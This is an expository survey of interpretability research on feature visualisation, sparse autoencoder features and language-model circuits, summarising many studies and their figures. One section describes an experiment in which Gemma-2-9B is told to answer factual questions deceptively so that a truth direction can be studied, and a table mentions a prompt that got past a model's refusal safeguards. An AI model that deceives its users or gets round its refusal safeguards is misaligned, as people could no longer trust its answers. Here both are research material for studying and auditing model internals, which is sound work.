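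The theorems are also less damaging than they sound, for two reasons. First, they measure the error at the worst possible image, and most possible images look like static. A unit might be unpredictable on those images but predictable on photographs. Second, they are about predicting a unit's response, while a researcher may only want to know which property the unit responds to. Someone who labelled both A and B "fur" would be right about the property and wrong only about how much fur each unit needs to respond.

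Researchers also usually know more about a unit than the theorems assume. Olah's team read the weights leading into the curve detectors and tested the detectors on drawn curves, so those units were not black boxes. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend always combining visualisation with other methods, and using it to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. Their advice holds even if trained units are much more predictable than the theorems assume, because a visualisation alone can't show how predictable a particular unit is.

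### Checking pictures against photographs

Visualisations are most often accompanied by photographs that strongly activate the unit. These pass the sanity check automatically because they are photographs. But like visualisations, they are chosen to maximise activation, only from a smaller collection of images, and Geirhos and colleagues note that their theorems also apply to such photographs. Two simple functions can have the same ten strongest images and behave differently even on images similar to those ten.

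O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, demonstrated the problem by deliberately planting a bias in a small network. They trained it to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart, using images in which squares tended to be on the left. The six images with the highest score for "square" were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. The researchers then drew six images at random from around the point where the score changes sign, and three of these showed other shapes on the left. Six images are a tiny sample, but a picture of a large square would have matched the top six without revealing that the network used position.

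The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports a similar pattern in 100 random units of an 18-layer ResNet. As the range of activations widened from the very highest to include lower ones, the labels that best fitted the units were more often colours and less often scenes. A match between a visualisation and the top photographs is therefore evidence about a unit's strong responses, but not about its moderate ones, which are far more frequent.

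Optimised pictures sometimes reveal a pattern that is hard to see in the photographs. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualised features inside Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise step by step. The images that most activated one sparse autoencoder feature had no object or texture in common. The feature's optimised pictures consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the images did share a diagonal composition. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for this kind of hypothesis.

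The pictures drove that feature to 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4. Optimisation also drove one ordinary unit to 14.3, compared with a normal range of 3 to 5, and its pictures were a jumble of eyes, paws and feathers. Exceeding the normal range therefore doesn't show whether a picture is misleading or reliable. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye, and their optimisation produced noise unless it started from an image the generator had made with the same feature turned up.

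### Keeping pictures close to natural images

If the problem is that optimised pictures differ too much from photographs, one remedy is to make them more similar. Instead of maximising the unit's activation, Görgün and colleagues take photographs that activate the unit and adjust the picture until its activations in each earlier feature map have a similar spread to those of the photographs. To compare the spreads, they sort both sets of values and pair them in order, from largest to smallest. A picture that repeats a dog's eye thirty times produces too many high values and so matches poorly. They also weight each activation by its contribution to the unit, so that grass behind a bird doesn't end up in the picture for a unit that responds to beaks.

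CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, correctly identified 66.6% of these pictures for the 50-layer ResNet, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. It identified 12.9% of the pictures made with MACO, an earlier method that keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs, and 6.7% of those made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The new pictures also did best in a study with 58 people.

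The method's target is almost exactly what the sanity check measures, so a high score would be weaker evidence for it than for a method that had not used photographs in this way. The method also takes its photographs from those that activate the unit most, so anything missing from them will be missing from the picture too.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps the activation but weighs it against how natural an image is. Instead of searching for the single best image, it draws samples in proportion to

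$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the image according to a diffusion model trained on photographs, $a(x)$ is the activation and $\beta$ sets its influence. With $\beta = 1$, an image a million times less probable than another needs an activation about 14 higher to be equally likely to appear. A freakish image can still win, but only if the unit responds to it very strongly.

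The researchers tested this on 100 random features of DINOv3 and adjusted every method to reach about the same activation as the top photographs. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The samples averaged 2.92 and MACO's pictures 1.92. Since activation was roughly equal, the difference must come from which of the many similarly activating images each method produces.

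*DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt so that Stable Diffusion generates images that activate the chosen units. *A Distributional View* objects that a prompt can convey only what its text encoder can express, and many features are too fine-grained for words. A related prompt-based method scored 1.95 in the same study.

Relying on a generator has another drawback besides the usual doubt about which model a picture reflects. *A Distributional View* acknowledges that a preference for natural images may hide evidence that matters to the classifier but looks unnatural. If the classifier responds to a strange texture, for example, a method that always returns plausible photographs will conceal it.

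More realistic images can also produce less activation. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates images to raise or lower the activity that a model predicts in regions of the human brain. The method arranges compressed descriptions of photographs so that those with high and low activity cluster around two separate points. It then moves a new photograph's description towards one of the points and generates an image from the result. These images were more realistic than those of an earlier method for all seven regions tested, and they lowered activity more effectively. But they raised activity less for three regions, including one that responds to faces, where the increase was 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the earlier method.

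### The strongest response and the clearest picture

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a model that predicts activity across the brain's surface from a video. They optimised still images for seven visual regions, with five attempts each. They used no generator, so any face in the images would have to come from the model. The images for the face region contained eyes, noses and jaws. Those for a region that responds to movement had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph of something moving.

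These were the model's predicted responses for the face region:

| Image | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised picture | 0.339 |

The optimised picture activated the region about four times as strongly as the photograph, but Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, and another might have done better. A colour version of the optimised picture reached 0.343, almost the same as the grey one, with fine, meaningless texture over the face.

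Among the attempts, the picture that looked most clearly like a face did not produce the highest activity. Bladon and Bent therefore advise looking at several attempts to choose a representative picture, rather than taking the one with the highest activity. That works for the face region because neuroscientists already know what it responds to. For a unit that nobody understands, the most recognisable picture may just be the one that best matches what the researcher expected to see, and researchers can check this only by testing the unit on new images.

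## Sparse autoencoder features that are readable but have weak effects

Better pictures cannot help much with a polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things. Such units are common in both language models and image classifiers, so since about 2023 many researchers have looked for meaning in directions instead of single neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton used to find the missing curve detectors. The features it finds are open to the same two objections as readable neurons, that the label may be wrong and that the feature may hardly affect the output.

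### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a layer has only two units, but the network has to represent three topics that rarely occur together. It can give each topic its own direction, such as (1, 0) for law, (−0.5, 0.87) for music and (−0.5, −0.87) for chess. The first unit then has the same value for music and chess, so it is ambiguous by itself. A list of the three directions removes the ambiguity, because each text matches a single entry.

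A sparse autoencoder learns such a list from many examples of a layer's activity, without any labels. It works in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The encoder turns the layer's activity $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the entries that remain, each multiplied by its value $z_i$. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, the directions and the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ until the rebuilt activity $\hat{x}$ is close to the original. To make the list sparse, some autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest entries, a design called TopK. Others add the sum of the entries to the training loss, which pushes active entries toward zero.

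Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's hidden layer is called a feature. One autoencoder for GPT-2 small represents 768 activation values with 24,576 features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats sparse autoencoder features as a set of classifiers that nobody has labelled yet.

Researchers ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the layer's activity. They can also steer the model by adding a chosen multiple of $d_i$, whether or not the feature was active.

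### Labels from the most activating text

Tens of thousands of features are too many to read by hand, so researchers usually have a language model label them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes Anthropic's procedure. A language model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a description. The model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

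Many labels are based only on the passages that activate the feature most. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) labels features this way, but treats the labels as aids for the reader, not as definitive names. Like the photographs that most activate a neuron, these passages show only the strongest responses. A feature whose strongest passages are all about chess might respond weakly to every kind of contest, and those weak responses could be far more common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples documents from across a feature's range of activity, which could expose a label that is too narrow.

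Even a perfect description of when a feature fires does not show what the feature does, because the labelling procedure doesn't use the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that fires strongly on the word "primary". When the researchers strengthened it greatly, the model just repeated "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". They distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which directly influence the words the model writes. Features that scored highly as input features were not necessarily useful for steering.

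### Three reasons for a weak effect

If a feature has a convincing label, such as "references to chess", but ablating it hardly changes the model's output, the feature may be a by-product of the autoencoder. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the model's activations, and a feature can help with that without matching anything the model uses in its computation.

Alternatively, the feature may be real but carry information that the model doesn't use, like unit B in the example of the two sentiment units. Or its effect may depend on context. It might favour different words in different prompts, so that no consistent effect appears, or it might matter only in prompts that the test left out.

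Researchers have to rule out redundancy before considering other explanations for a weak effect. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single feature rarely changed behaviour that the researchers knew it was tied to. They used steering instead, because it adds a signal rather than removing one of several copies.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) give a clear example of features with weak individual effects in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. When they pushed the model's activity away from any one of three features, it could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they pushed it away from all three at once, some of the answers became sentences full of placeholders. A strict test flagged 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they pushed in random directions that distorted the activity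 equally.

### Features tied to single tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A feature that fires for only one token is the easiest kind to check, because there is little doubt about its meaning and it should affect the model's score for that token. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated such features in several language models and measured how the token's score changed wherever the feature had been active. They compared each single-token feature with a random feature from the same autoencoder that had similar average activity but was not tied to a single token.

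In 178 of 208 layers, ablating the single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than ablating the controls. GemmaScope, BatchTopK and LlamaScope in the table are families of autoencoders:

| Language model | Autoencoder | Layers with a significant effect | Features whose token kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
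| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

The team chose features whose directions aligned with the token's vector in the model's vocabulary, so subtracting them might lower the token's score simply because of that alignment. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests when the controls were similarly aligned.

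A significant effect can still be small. For ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the features, ablation lowered the token's score by 0.063 on average. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, that reduces the token's odds by about 6%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

The average change also varied with depth. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, it was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Ablations in early layers disrupted the layers that followed more than ablations in late layers did, though early layers also have more layers after them.

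The last column of the table helps to explain the weak effects. Cho and colleagues ranked all the tokens by how strongly the layer's activity favoured each one, then ablated the feature and ranked them again. A token "kept its rank" if it fell to no worse than about twice its old position. Both rankings used the same layer's activity, before any later layer could respond. If a token kept its rank, the rest of that activity must still have favoured it, so the feature had captured only part of the model's information about the token.

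How much of that information a feature captures depends on the autoencoder. LlamaScope's features look the most redundant, but Cho and colleagues tested them on different language models from the others, so the difference could come from the models. The comparison on Gemma-3-1B avoids this problem because both autoencoders were tested on the same model. One gives significant effects in 9 of 26 layers and the other in 18 of 25. This difference favours the by-product explanation for the weak effects, because the model's use of a token can't depend on which autoencoder a researcher trains afterwards.

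### A toy model with known features

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so we can't compare an autoencoder's features with them. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) therefore used a tiny artificial network that compresses 32 known features into 8 numbers. The network learned to represent 22 of the features and dropped the 10 least important. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 entries on the 8 numbers and looked for the entry closest to each known feature.

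Bal measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Bal ignored the sign, as is usual, and counted a feature as recovered if the similarity was at least 0.90. The causal test was to present each feature alone, set its matching entry to zero and check whether the network's output for that feature fell.

Some entries had almost exactly the right direction but never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. This happened for 2 of the 22 recovered features in a good autoencoder and 3 of 18 in a deliberately poor one. The abstract gives a higher figure, "up to 77%" of recovered features, which comes from an earlier run of the poor autoencoder. In that run, 17 of 22 matched entries never fired, but only one of the 17 had reached the 0.90 threshold.

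The perfectly placed but inert entries came from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8 were such a pair, with a cosine similarity of −0.9998. Suppose feature 1 adds +1 along their shared line and feature 8 adds −1. An entry pointing in feature 1's direction gets a positive input from feature 1 and fires. It gets a negative input from feature 8, which the encoder replaces with zero, so it doesn't fire. The entry is still a near-perfect match for both features if the sign is ignored.

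Steering gave the opposite result from ablation. When Bal forced the entry to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, feature 8's output rose by about 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The network clearly responds to feature 8, so unused information can't explain the null result from ablation. That result arose partly because the autoencoder's entries can't be negative, and partly because the matching rule counts an exact opposite as a success. Keeping track of the sign would have flagged these cases in advance.

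Bal also tried the method on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, using example prompts for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matching entries never fired. Seven matches are far too few to estimate how common the problem is. One entry was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so even the best match can be a poor label.

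### Effects that change with context

Earlier research had reported that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, took this as their starting point and asked whether a feature has the same effect each time it is active. They used three types of autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they recorded how ablation changed the scores of all the words in the vocabulary, $\Delta_i$, in each of $n$ contexts. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

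$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

If ablating a feature always lowers the score for "France" and changes nothing else, $C$ is 1. If it lowers only the score for "apple" in one prompt and only the score for "car" in another, the two changes are at right angles, so their similarity is 0.

Consistent effects were rare. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 features that were active in nearly all examples of tasks such as copying a word, applying a made-up rule or translating. Only three had a single consistent direction of effect. Among features selected because they affected the model's knowledge of which country a city is in, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a single consistent direction. Depending on the autoencoder, between 14% and 36% of these country features had effects confined to a few directions.

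The inconsistent features could still have strong effects. In one task, the model had to pick the right label according to rules given in the prompt. Ablating nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating 20 control sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the selected features lowered accuracy more than ablating the controls in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, although in the weakest case accuracy was 95.7% for the selected features and 98.3% for the controls.

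This is good evidence for the context explanation. A feature that helps to copy whatever word the prompt supplies has to raise the score of a different word each time. But the measure ignores the size of each change, so a tiny, noisy effect counts as much as a large one, which may exaggerate the inconsistency. The team also didn't select features for having clear descriptions, so we can't tell from the study how often clearly described features are weak.

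A label can also fit only part of a feature's range. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature that responded most strongly to passages suggesting the label "AI self-disclaimer", such as "as an AI, I have no feelings". The model made such remarks in 87.5% of its normal answers to questions about its identity. A moderate push along the feature replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A stronger push removed the disclaimers altogether. Pushing along a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B produced a cleaner switch, to answers written as "we".

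*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether translation features in Gemma models change behaviour across many languages. Of 22 features that had passed a strict selection test, only one had robust effects. This result alone doesn't show whether the model never uses the other 21 or whether they work in only some languages.

### Features aligned with a truth direction

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) began with a direction that affects a model's behaviour and asked which features account for its effect. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively, with "True" or "False". A known direction in the layer they studied separates true statements from false ones, and removing it changed 18.1% of the answers.

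An autoencoder with 16,384 features gave them several ways to choose 16 features to ablate. One was to take those whose directions lay closest to the truth direction. Another was to take features that ranked high both for this alignment and for how sensitive the model's answer was to them. These were the results:

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Change in the reading along the truth direction |
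|---|---|---|
| 16 chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 chosen by alignment and sensitivity | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 most aligned | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes weren't a sign that it had broken down. The most aligned features were also active, since ablating them removed 13.9% of the size of the layer's activity, compared with 5.7% for those chosen by alignment and sensitivity. Ablating the most aligned features had a larger effect on what an observer could read from the layer but a smaller effect on the answer. This favours the second explanation, that the model contains the information but makes little use of it.

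However, the features in the top row had the largest effect on the answers, although the researchers chose them without using the answers. They combined only how closely each feature aligned with the truth direction and how active it was. So the truth direction is a useful guide to which features matter, provided that features aren't ranked by geometry alone. The gap between the middle two rows also narrowed, to 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

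The features that changed the answers seem to push the model towards saying "True" whatever the facts are, which is not a mechanism for honesty. In one test, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### What selection scores identify

Researchers usually pick features for steering or ablation by how closely their activity correlates with some behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores generally can't determine what an intervention will do. The two sentiment units are a simple case, because both correlate equally well with the output but only unit A affects it.

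Their general argument adds something invisible to the model. Let $F(x)$ be the output for activity $x$, and let $\zeta$ be a direction at right angles to every difference between the activities in the data. If $x_1$ is one of those activities, the function

$$F'(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on all the data. But $F$ and $F'$ respond differently to an edit with a component along $\zeta$. No score calculated only from the observed activities and outputs can say which function is the real one, so none can fix the size of the edit's effect, or even its sign.

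How much this matters depends on how much of the edit lies outside the variation in the data. In the experiments, nearly all of it did, but each group had at most eleven prompts, and a larger sample would cover more directions.

The remedy is to use the model's derivatives, which can distinguish $F$ from $F'$. For an edit $\Delta(x)$, Guo and colleagues calculate its expected effect as

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big]$$

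which is the edit multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, averaged over prompts. They compared derivatives with a straight-line fit between a feature's activity and the output, in four language models. For single-feature ablations that had some effect, derivatives predicted correctly whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. The straight-line fit managed only 17% to 35%. It did worse than a coin toss partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. The fit used only the last token, and many of the features fired only at earlier ones.

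In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature a selection method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.

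The team also split the error of the straight-line fit into three parts. The first arises when the effect comes from other activity correlated with the feature, which is the case of unused information. The second arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts, which is a form of context dependence. The third comes from curvature in the model's response. For steering, where the edit is the same in every prompt, correlated activity and curvature both contributed substantially. The study therefore supports unused information as one of several causes of weak effects. However, derivatives describe only small changes, and the predictions based on them failed for most features when the team steered at five times a feature's maximum activity.

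A feature's description can also include its effects from the start. *From Input to Output* (2026) labels features by both what activates them and how the output changes when a researcher intervenes on them. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, selecting features this way scored 30.5% higher on a combined measure of steering quality and coverage than selecting them by an output score alone. Choosing an autoencoder for its readability seems to help much less. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of about −0.07 between an autoencoder's interpretability score and how much feature selection improved its steering.

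### Large effects that are by-products

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that ignoring labels and ranking features by how much damage their ablation does can favour by-products of the autoencoder. They trained several autoencoders on the same activity from GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. On average, about 47 of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage in one autoencoder had no close match in another. Features determined by GPT-2 itself should have recurred.

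The cause was a few enormous activations, which made a single direction account for about 97% of the variation in the layer. An autoencoder has to rebuild this direction accurately but can do so in many ways. For example, it can produce (6, 0) from two features that contribute (3, 4) and (3, −4). The 4 and −4 cancel, but ablating one feature leaves nothing to cancel the other's. This disturbs the model even though the original activity contained nothing in that direction. In the four models that Delisle and Tan checked, removing only the parts outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

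Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards solved the problem. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in the affected models. Two Gemma models, in which the direction was less dominant, never had the problem.

So even a large effect doesn't prove that a feature belongs to the model. Two common tests of autoencoders can also give good results without learned features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder whose decoder directions stayed at random values scored 0.70 at isolating concepts, the same as a fully trained one. A version with partly frozen directions did at least as well as the trained autoencoder on a test of editing the model's knowledge.

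### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disputes of this kind come from making a claim of one type with evidence of another. They use a ladder of three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation shows what goes together, intervention shows what changes when somebody changes something else, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

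| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activity predicts whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether this layer produces the refusal |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new kinds of attack |
| For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a known change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked for that prompt | Whether it would work for other prompts |

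A feature's label is observational evidence, however accurately it predicts when the feature fires, and so are the scores that Guo and colleagues studied. Ablation and steering are interventions, so they can support claims about effects, but only for the edits and prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues add that even when an autoencoder rebuilds activity successfully, its list of features may not be the only possible one, a problem Delisle and Tan met in practice.

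In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use by convention without implying causation, so it measures loose wording more than false findings.

One objection is that interpretability only needs to succeed on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over only if the test has ruled out other explanations of the model's internals that would pass it but fail elsewhere. This reply is convincing for safety, where the most important cases are often untested. It is less convincing for a tool that people can keep checking as they use it.

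The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with a feature and once without it. The researcher still has to specify what else stays fixed, because each choice gives a correct answer to a different question. When GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John, for example, removing the three main heads would do more damage if the compensating heads were held at their usual values than if they could respond.

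## Language-model circuits chosen by effect before they are interpreted

Many of the experiments so far started with units or features that seemed to have a clear meaning, then tested whether they mattered to the network. Some researchers now work in the opposite order. They choose one output of a language model, find the features that change it, and only then ask what those features respond to. Features found this way matter for at least that output, but they may turn out to be unreadable.

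### Estimating a feature's effect

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ that summarises the output. Here $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure a feature's effect, they would run the model on the first prompt but give the feature the value it has on the second:

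$$E(a) = m(x_1 \mid a = a_2) - m(x_1)$$

Here $x_1$ is the first prompt, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the feature's values on the two prompts. This takes a separate run for every feature, and the model has several autoencoders per layer, each with tens of thousands of features. Marks and colleagues therefore began with an estimate:

$$\hat{E}(a) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_2 - a_1)$$

Multiplying the derivative by the full change in the feature assumes that $m$ keeps changing at the same rate. The estimate takes little compute because one backward calculation through the model gives the derivatives for all the features.

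Suppose a model has three features, A, B and C, and $m = -2A - 3\min(C, 1)$. All three are more active after "The teacher" than after "The teachers", but $m$ doesn't depend on B:

| Feature | Value after "teacher" | Value after "teachers" | Derivative | Estimated effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The estimate is right for A and B, although B changes the most and would make a good singular-noun detector. But it misses C, the most important feature, because $m$ stops changing with C once C exceeds 1. Changing C slightly from 2 therefore has no effect on $m$, while changing it to 0 raises $m$ by 3.

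One remedy is to average the derivative over the whole path from the first value to the second. For C, the derivative is 0 for half of the path and −3 for the other half, so the average is −1.5. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives the correct effect of 3. Marks and colleagues averaged over ten points along the path. When they compared estimates with measured effects on 30 prompts, the simple formula was mostly accurate but underestimated some components in early layers. Averaging corrected much of this underestimation.

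They then kept the features with the largest estimated effects and tested the whole set by intervening on the model.

### How much of the behaviour a few features preserve

The main test was subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. In the hardest kind, the model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and not "do". Marks and colleagues kept the chosen features and fixed all the others at their average values. They scored the result with a measure called faithfulness:

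$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average result for the intact model, $m(C)$ the result with only the circuit working normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every component set to its average value. If these are 4, 3 and 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

Fewer than 100 nodes, each usually one feature at one position in the sentence, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the chosen features to their average values and leaving the rest unchanged. Doing this to just a few features eliminated the model's performance on the task. With neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 to preserve half the performance and had to remove hundreds to eliminate it.

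Some nodes, however, have no meaning. They represent the part of a layer's activity that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, which was 1% to 15% of the variation. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed these error nodes from the model's running total. The researchers also left the earliest layers intact, because features there tend to respond to particular words that might not appear in the test sentences.

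A circuit small enough for a person to annotate may have to leave out a lot. For the sentences about athletes and managers, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained. The resulting diagram makes sense, with some features detecting whether the subject is singular or plural, others detecting the start of the clause between subject and verb, and later ones favouring the matching verb. But the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depended on things missing from the diagram.

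Marks and colleagues also asked people to rate how interpretable neurons and features were, from 0 to 100. They compared random ones with the 30 that had the largest estimated effects on each of two tasks:

| | Random | Most important for verb agreement | Most important for a classifier of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| Autoencoder features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

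This is close to a direct test of the second premise of the argument from unimportance, that units with clear meanings are no more important than the rest. The neuron scores fit the premise, since important neurons were about as hard to read as random ones, but the feature scores count against it. However, raters also saw which words' probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated a feature, which may have made features with strong effects easier to describe. Many of the important features for the biographies also simply detected words such as "he" or women's names, which are easy to recognise.

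### Editing a classifier by judging its features

The biographies came from an experiment that made practical use of people's interpretations of features. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activity to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. This allowed the classifier to succeed by detecting gender, which it largely relied on.

They found a circuit of 67 nodes that affected the classifier's answers, read the features and judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession. One of these responded to words about women and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept others, such as one that responded to "nurse" and "RN". They then ablated the 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

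| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features ablated using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

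The worst group is whichever combination of gender and profession the classifier got wrong most often. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of gender labels. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

This is good evidence that people read the features correctly, but the task was easy. A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports 85.6% accuracy after ablating only ten features, all from the point where the model first turns each word into numbers. Features at that point can reflect little more than the words themselves. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies, then training a new classifier on an earlier layer, gave 93.7%. The critique attributes the problem to the dataset and doesn't conclude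 that the method is bad.

Deleting words works only if somebody already suspects that gender is the problem, but a list of influential features could reveal a problem nobody expected. This experiment couldn't show that advantage because the researchers had created the bias themselves.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the figure of 1,500 neurons resulted from two choices in how researchers made the comparison. The figure had seemed to confirm that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining language models.

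The first was what they counted as a neuron. Most neurons in a language model belong to blocks called MLPs. Each neuron has its own activation, and a set of weights mixes the activations of all the neurons in the block to produce the block's output. The earlier comparison used the individual numbers in this output, each of which combines the activations of thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing. On the same four kinds of sentence, in Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller for similar performance. They suggest this is because the model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favours representing useful quantities in single neurons, while nothing similar favours the individual numbers in the output.

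The second choice was how to estimate effects. Arora and colleagues replaced the ten-point average with RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, fixed at the value that gives the right result for the current prompt. Where the model multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, RelP also halves the derivative. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12. Multiplying each signal by its derivative gives $3 \times 4$ and $4 \times 3$, a total of 24, so halving the derivatives makes the contributions add up to 12.

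With both changes, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons preserved nearly all of its performance on the task, and averaging them destroyed nearly all of it. Autoencoder features did no better, although neurons had still been somewhat behind them before the change of method. The final tests used the original model, so the result doesn't depend on RelP's simplifications being accurate. In two Gemma models, neurons were again competitive with autoencoder features.

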